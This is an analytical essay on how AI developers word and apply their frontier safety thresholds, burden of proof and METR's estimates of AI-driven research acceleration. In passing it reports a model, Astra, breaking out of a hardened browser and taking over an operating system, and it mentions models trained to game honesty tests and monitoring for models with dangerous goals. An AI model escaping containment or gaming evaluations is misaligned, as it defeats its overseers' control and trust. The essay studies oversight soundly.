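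The response is much less demanding than the trigger suggests. Anthropic promises to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons, and to advise policymakers. It thinks developers should go further and make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. That would probably mean level 4 on a security scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. But Anthropic presents these stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model only in a few situations that depend on its competitors.

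Anthropic's trigger for known weapons is less precise than its response. A model meets the trigger if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Nobody can say in advance how much help is significant. In response, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) "at least as robust as" the first ones it deployed for this purpose. An outside tester could check this by attacking the old and new classifiers in the same way and comparing the results.

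Anthropic is most exact about what it will publish. It promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and will show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Anyone can tell if it misses a report. But Anthropic could keep these promises and still release a model it had described as dangerous in its own report, as long as it explained why the benefits justified the risk. It says its published goals for improving its safeguards are "not hard commitments".

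Anthropic's list of triggers also omits cyber operations. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed its references to them when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, and version 3.4 still has no threshold for them. A few months after the rewrite, OpenAI declared that one of its models had crossed its highest cyber threshold.

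### When OpenAI's halt ends

OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open a new route to severe harm, so it needs such safeguards during development as well. OpenAI described these as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

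The High threshold for biology is less clear. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This defines the baseline but not how much assistance counts as meaningful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. It also pointed out that the cyber threshold requires a model to automate the work, although a model might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. In Altman's terms, the threshold is incomplete as well as imprecise. The critique expressed less concern about misuse of models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can withdraw them. This is a reasonable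 argument for tolerating loose wording about releases, but it doesn't cover stolen copies of a model.

At the Critical level, OpenAI makes a firm promise to "halt further development" "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, that clause lets development resume once the company has written the standard, though another part of the framework requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. In April 2025 the standard did not yet exist, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

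OpenAI had to apply this wording to its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described further restrictions, including a two-week pause in one kind of training, and promised to revise the framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later.

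These restrictions were substantial, and OpenAI said they had caused great cost and delay. But OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required while that model was waiting for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, but did not say what figure would have been too low. Outsiders could therefore see that OpenAI had slowed down, but not check whether it had halted for as long as it had promised.

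### Precise and open wording in the same policies

The other three companies use different combinations. In Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold for biological and similar weapons when it gives people with modest resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company then prepares a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, called a safety case, and an internal body decides whether it is adequate. In its framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" leaves much open to interpretation, because it depends on what people could do with other tools. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for release only if, in tests, it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons.

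The table sorts examples by how clear the trigger is and how clear the company's first step is. Few of these policies specify when a halt ends.

| | Precise response | Open response |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise trigger** | OpenAI, self-improvement: a generation of progress in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of 2024; "halt further development".<br>xAI, restricted questions: one in 20 or more answered; the model fails the release criterion. | Anthropic, new weapons: the model replaces one of a few hundred specialists; existing protections cover more requests, and stronger ones are only a recommendation. |
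| **Open trigger** | OpenAI, cyberattacks: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; "halt further development".<br>Anthropic, known weapons: "significantly help"; classifiers "at least as robust as" the first ones.<br>Meta, catastrophic misuse: the model uniquely enables it; development stops. | OpenAI, known biological threats: "meaningful counterfactual assistance"; safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.<br>Google DeepMind, weapons: enough help to add severe harm; safeguards that an internal body finds adequate. |

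OpenAI appears in three of the four cells and Anthropic in two, so it makes little sense to call either company's whole policy precise or vague.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies more systematically in December 2025, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they supplied quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, under a policy it has since replaced, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

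Most companies used discretionary wording for major steps such as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. They also tended to put off specifying their safeguards, and typically described research directions instead of specific safeguards for models that might escape human control.

The scores allow a rough test of whether ignorance explains the gaps. The best-practice column shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest framework on each criterion.

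| Area | Best practice | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

At least some of the gaps in the companies' documents must have a cause other than ignorance, such as a wish for discretion or a lack of attention. Risk analysis for advanced AI is a young science, but companies have known how to organise audits and risk committees for decades. If ignorance were the main problem, the typical company should score far better on governance than on analysis, but it scores only three points higher. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. This test is rough because the criteria differ between areas. The scores also depend on the researchers'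 judgement and reflect whether a commitment appears in the document, not its quality or whether the company keeps it.

No company scored as much as 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, which requires giving both a severity and a probability. OpenAI, for example, specifies how severe a disaster must be for each of its two frameworks to apply, but not what probability of one it would accept. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Instead of giving a probability, the *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the risk must stay "within acceptable levels".

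### What a number buys

Agreement on whether a company has crossed a numerical line is useful only if the line is somewhere near the danger.

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies above 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the total before training begins:

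operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, which it learns from small pieces of text called tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used only 37 billion of its parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's model beat Meta's on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, but only Meta's was above the European threshold.

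Fixed compute limits also become a worse measure of danger over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in 27 months. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could also unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Its Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal compute limits.

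Such limits still work well as a first filter because they are easy to apply and a false alarm does little damage. A developer that crosses California's threshold has to publish information about its model, which is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. European regulators can also extend their rules to a dangerous model below their threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is safe. A rule that stopped all training at 10²⁶ operations would be much harder to defend, since it would block harmless models and miss dangerous small ones.

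xAI's numbers were closer to the behaviour it feared, but a test score can also give false comfort. Suppose a model answers one restricted question in 20 and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success. Someone who tried 20 times would then have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but a determined misuser can also learn from each refusal.

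xAI used a benchmark called MASK, which pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The model had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases, so one that was dishonest in 49 percent of them would pass. It is hard to see why the danger of losing control would begin at 50 percent. A company can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it honest elsewhere.

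OpenAI's numerical trigger for self-improvement is more closely related to the danger, but it may be met too late. A model counts as Critical if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have gone through about three generations of models before the trigger was met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but the company would have to decide what "superhuman" means.

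Exact numbers can also put a company in breach of its own rules over minor lapses. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also not designed its tests in one area with the required sixfold safety margin, because its methods could not reliably predict that far ahead. Anthropic then extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. The three-day delay hardly mattered, but the missing margin did, because it was meant to stop a model from becoming dangerous between tests. If the policy had required only regular tests with a suitable margin, Anthropic might not have reported either lapse.

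### Why drafters leave terms open

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, explains why lawmakers might leave terms open even when they aren't trying to avoid commitment. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to determine the right speed, but a standard takes more work to use, because drivers must guess what a court would think and courts must consider each case afresh. Rules are therefore better when similar cases keep recurring, and standards are better when cases are rare or unfamiliar.

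The number of cases at which a rule starts to pay for itself is:

(extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving each time someone applies it)

Whether a precise threshold saves money depends on how many models a company assesses before the threshold goes out of date. Suppose a precise threshold costs $10 million to research and write, and an open one costs $1 million. Assessing each model costs $500,000 with the precise threshold and $2 million with the open one. These figures are invented, but on them the precise threshold costs $9 million more to write and saves $1.5 million per model, so it breaks even after six models. If new science forces the company to rewrite the threshold after four models, it doesn't break even.

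Biology should therefore be a good subject for precise triggers. Companies face nearly the same question about known weapons with every major model, whereas AI research will become fully automated only once. Yet the frameworks tend to be more precise about automated research. Anthropic uses the phrase "significantly help" for known weapons but gives numerical tests for automated research, including whether models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's "1/5th" figure also concerns AI research. This may be because a company can measure research from its own records, while measuring help with weapons requires long and expensive trials with human volunteers. Companies may also be reluctant to publish a figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

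The responses fit Kaplow's theory better. Anthropic can describe its protections against known weapons in some detail because it has been running them since 2025. For automated research, where nobody has experience, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

The same theory helps to judge Anthropic's decision to leave its higher safety levels largely undefined. Waiting made sense in 2023 because a detailed rule for level 4 would probably have gone out of date before anyone used it. But in March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Less than two months later, it applied its level 3 protections to a model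 for the first time. Williams and Freund point out that the level 4 standards were never clearly defined. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic stopped listing required controls for future models and called such lists "overly rigid".

That objection has some force for automated research. Anthropic revised its trigger in April 2026 and again in July, and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Making a threshold exact is probably not worth the effort if it needs rewriting every three months. The objection is much less convincing for security. RAND has already written a scale that companies can use, and Anthropic cites level 4 of that scale in the recommendations. Adopting that standard as a commitment would take almost no drafting work. Meeting it would be expensive, and Anthropic says it is unwilling to bind itself while rivals remain free to do less. Kaplow's argument is about the effort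 of writing rules, so it can't justify leaving a term open because the rule would be expensive to obey.

His argument also assumes that a court will interpret the standard. If drivers could decide for themselves whether their speed had been excessive, the ban would achieve very little. Anthropic accepts that outside parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that decision. Courts also publish their reasons and follow them in later cases, so a standard gradually becomes more like a rule. A company could likewise publish why it judged one model to be over or under a threshold, then treat those reasons as binding for the next. OpenAI's account of how Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took over an operating system could serve as such a precedent, because it gives some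 meaning to "hardened" and "critical", though it doesn't clarify "many".

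## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A company with a clearly worded threshold still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it. Tests can stop being informative, studies can finish too late, and people can disagree about what to compare the results with. Anthropic faced these problems in 2025 with a loosely worded threshold for biological weapons and in 2026 with a numerical one for automated AI research, which left less room for disagreement but didn't eliminate it.

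### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Early models failed easy biology quizzes, so developers could conclude that those models had not crossed the threshold. Once most models score close to full marks, the test is saturated, and a pass is weak evidence that a model has crossed it, because an amateur with the right answers may still lack the skill to use them in a laboratory.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

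A trial by the research group Active Site shows how this happens. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models as well as the internet. About 5 percent of the people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet the people with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. By the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released better models than the ones the participants had used.

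Anthropic had less evidence than this when it had to decide about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a small trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The plans scored an average of 25 percent when participants had only the internet and 63 percent when they also had the model without its safeguards, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so at the extremes the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3.

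On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, though it had narrowed the wording of that level's security standard eight days earlier. It had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model.

The decision followed from a change in the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2023 policy had relied on tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced them in October 2024 with a requirement to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the threshold. It thought fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict. Under the new rule, doubt about whether a model was far enough from the threshold was a reason to apply safeguards. If the rule had required proof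 that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, the same trial would have led to no new safeguards.

Precaution solved Anthropic's own problem, but admitting that it couldn't rule out a danger made what Anthropic called a "weak external case" for governments and other companies to act.

### A threshold at double speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks less open to this kind of doubt. Version 3.4 of the policy gives two routes to meeting it:

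- *Replacement.* Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- *Acceleration.* Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

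Anthropic's second route requires the current rate to be double both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training normally grows threefold in a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double speed has an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not an 18-fold one. In general:

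yearly scale-up = 9ᵃ

Here *a* is the rate of progress as a multiple of the normal rate. Because *a* is an exponent, small differences in it have a large effect when *a* is large.

The words "or expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast, before it observes the doubling. To observe it, Anthropic would have to train the models, test them and fit a trend to the scores, and by then the faster research would already have happened. OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement has this weakness. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast as they could check a test result.

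In July 2026, Anthropic also considered a case where progress would be much slower without AI, but the overall rate has stayed the same because other sources of progress have dried up. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. An estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's research therefore can't show on its own that the company has met the threshold.

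### Faster staff and faster progress

Companies can't measure the pace of research directly, so they use proxies. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a staff survey in arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

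Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer's daily output of code had risen eightfold, but warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A model can easily write more lines than a task needs.

Even "productivity" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model and proposes a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if each of its technical employees could fit four hours of work into every hour. The author thought a gain of that size very unlikely at the time. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by October 2026 Anthropic's staff were estimating their own gain at about 12 times on average.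 The figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for staff does not mean that models improve 12 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the two figures differ so much. In Anthropic's own example of the calculation, training compute keeps growing threefold a year, so an 81-fold scale-up in a year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

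Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In that model, if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easiest ideas. The staff's twelvefold estimate is therefore compatible with a doubling of progress. But the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, and people are poor judges of their own speed, so the poll can't establish that the doubling has happened.

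### From "less than a factor of 2" to "roughly two"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating than before, because the company's best tests based on research tasks had saturated. Anthropic told the public that leading indicators showed progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2".

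The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to the private version and published its findings on 5 November. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's example, a rate of 1.97 gives a 76-fold yearly scale-up instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for any available measurement to detect reliably.

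In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

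Anthropic only had to act once it determined that it had met the threshold, so it could continue as before while the evidence remained borderline. If it had promised to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could rule this out, METR's finding would have been enough to trigger a response in the summer.

### METR's estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a second, broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, meaning those with gradable results, and METR was unsure how well it carried over to more open-ended work.

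The main published measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The table gives METR's results as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The right-hand column converts them using Anthropic's ninefold example. The conversion assumes the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so it only shows how large the uncertainty is.

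| METR's estimate | Rate compared with before October 2025 | Yearly scale-up in the ninefold example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising | 81 (17 to 729) |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | 65 (27 to 470) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11 to 585 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22 |

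The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later jump look too big. It could also mean that other developers tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

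The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic safety report, to 1.9. An outsider without data on the internal models could therefore calculate correctly and still get a lower estimate.

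The policy's comparison with "the rate we'd expect" also requires separating AI's contribution from other causes of acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October, and that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is running at twice its old rate and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. AI has then made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2).

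Whether this meets the threshold depends on what "the rate we'd expect" means. If it means the old trend, twice that trend is enough. Zinner reads it as the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. On that reading, if AI's share of the increase stays at 80 percent, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old trend to be double the expected rate.

The other comparison is also uncertain, because METR used the average rate over 19 months but the policy refers to the fastest extended rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period ran 25 percent above that average, a rate of 2 would be 1.6 times the rate in that period. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, had not seen the redacted material and concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of the policy, but other readings are also reasonable.

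Readers also can't see most of the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could list what it had seen but not describe it, including estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real danger if faster AI research is itself the risk, but the same details are commercially valuable.

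Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced the crossing in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

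On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and the later one was about the company's rate of progress.

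In the prospectus, Anthropic didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't easily prove the forecast wrong. Faster progress next year would support the determination, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic had good reason for it in November. If progress doesn't speed up, Anthropic can say that something unexpected happened.

The news appeared in a prospectus. American law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements and important omissions in such documents, whereas Anthropic's safety policy contains no comparable penalty. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the filing changed the decision or only made it public sooner.

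### What the determination required

Anthropic did not have to stop training or releasing models. The policy lists what it will do about this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical work on developing AI, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- assess systematically how its models behave and whether they have acquired dangerous goals;
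- become better at breaking its own safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined;
- publish the results in risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

These are substantial projects, but the policy sets no date for finishing them. The stricter measures for the whole industry at this level remain recommendations, including controls that even Anthropic's chief executive could not get around. Any duty to delay a model still depends on competitors.

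Anthropic's duty to get an outside review is firmer but oddly worded. It applies whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. But the determination of 10 November concerned expected models and the overall rate of progress, so Anthropic could have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers this duty. The list above, however, promises outside review without this condition, which suggests that the review is due even if no such model exists yet. A company whose threshold can be met by a forecast should also make clear which duties begin with the forecast and which begin only when there is a model that crosses the threshold.

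In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow. In the report on Mythos 5.2, it had also promised to publish more soon about trends in acceleration. When Zinner checked on 12 November, neither Anthropic's newsroom nor its policy page had a separate announcement of the determination. The next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. Anthropic must discuss in it whether it has crossed the threshold and how its safeguards compare with its own recommendations.

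### Who has to prove the danger

A policy can specify in advance what the company will do when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a precautionary rule, the company treats a threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did when it paused some work on Astra. Under a rule that requires proof, the company continues as before until someone shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

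To compare them, suppose companies test 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The tests clear 50 harmless models and prove that 3 are dangerous. The other 47 remain in doubt, and 7 of them are in fact dangerous.

| Rule | Models treated as dangerous | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Positive proof | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The cost of the 40 false alarms depends on how the company responds. If it adds filters and security at $20 million per model, the false alarms cost $800 million, or about $114 million for each of the seven extra dangerous models caught. If it pauses each time at a cost of $400 million, they cost $16 billion, or about $2.3 billion for each extra dangerous model caught. The rule requiring proof avoids this expense but misses seven of the ten dangerous models.

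A company can therefore sensibly use different standards of proof for different responses. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a dangerous model, it should act when the chance of danger is above:

F / (F + M)

If M is $2 billion, the company should add the filters if the chance of danger is above 1 percent, but pause only if it is above about 17 percent. For the 47 models in doubt, the chance is 7 in 47, or about 15 percent, so the company should add the filters but not pause.

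The result depends on whose losses count. If society would lose $100 billion from an epidemic, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.4 percent. A company that counts only its own $2 billion loss will demand far more proof than the public would want.

Saturated tests lead to more false alarms under the precautionary rule. If the tests can no longer clear the 50 harmless models they could once clear, all 90 harmless models produce false alarms. Filters then become routine, which a company may accept even though they will sometimes block biologists with legitimate questions. But a company that had promised to pause in every doubtful case would have to pause every time, and it would soon want to change its promise. Under the rule requiring proof, companies can go on releasing dangerous models for as long as nobody has a test good enough to show that they are dangerous.

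An early-warning threshold, set below the level of real danger, can avoid some of this expense. METR described Anthropic's research threshold this way, so it could believe without contradiction that the July models might have crossed it and that they posed little risk. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The company said later versions might reach its critical level within months, and it began preparing safeguards.

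A false alarm costs less when the response is preparation. Suppose a company spends $100 million on security one year earlier than it needs to. If its cost of capital is 10 percent a year, starting early costs only $10 million, because the security will still be useful later. The company loses the full $100 million only if the danger never arrives. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds for automated research that come earlier, are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

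Faster progress, however, leaves less warning time. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a model would use up the sixfold safety margin of the company's 2023 policy in about ten months. At 81-fold growth, it would do so in about five. If the company also needs three months to notice that a model has passed the warning level, the time left for preparation falls from about seven months to two. To keep the original ten months, Anthropic would have to widen the margin from sixfold to 36-fold, and many more harmless models would then pass the warning level.

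## What companies did when a threshold became costly

An early warning helps only if the company acts on it even when doing so has serious downsides for the company. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each had to decide whether to do this more than once. Both changed their rules, or announced that they would, around the time they had to apply them, so the account of each case starts with what the rule required before the difficulty arose.

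### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Anthropic's level 3 security standard aims to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only one kind of insider threat, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised insider", an employee whom a capable foreign government has recruited or coerced. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans, which it called non-binding, to guard against other insiders with an insider threat programme, a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights, and fake weights to catch anyone snooping.

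By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was nearly ready, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological weapons. The company therefore had to meet the level 3 standard or hold the model back. On 14 May, it rewrote the footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. This removed skilled employees acting on their own and employees working for a government who were not highly sophisticated. Eight days later, Anthropic released the model and announced that its level 3 protections were in force.

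Anthropic logged the change as a "minor revision", and there is a reasonable argument for it. Some engineers need access to the weights to do their jobs, and it is much harder to stop a clever engineer from stealing them than an outsider. Level 3 was mainly meant to protect against people with modest resources, so it could justifiably leave the most capable insiders to a higher level.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the timing, arguing that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. The public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. If Anthropic's security already satisfied the old footnote, the new one only made the requirement somewhat clearer. If not, the change let Anthropic meet a requirement it would otherwise have missed. Few people would have suspected the second explanation if Anthropic had made the same change six months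 earlier.

If amendments had taken effect only after a 90-day wait, the new footnote would not have applied until 12 August. Anthropic would have had to show that it met the old standard, delay the model, or release it and admit the shortfall. The company applied the trigger strictly, treating doubt as a reason to act, but then made the required response easier to deliver.

### The promise to pause

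Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training until its safeguards were ready had not yet cost it much, because the level 3 safeguards proved affordable.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for fully automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an argument explaining how the model might pursue goals of its own and what the company had done about it. This took little enough work to do as a precaution, and Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The more demanding requirements, such as protection against hostile states, applied at higher levels.

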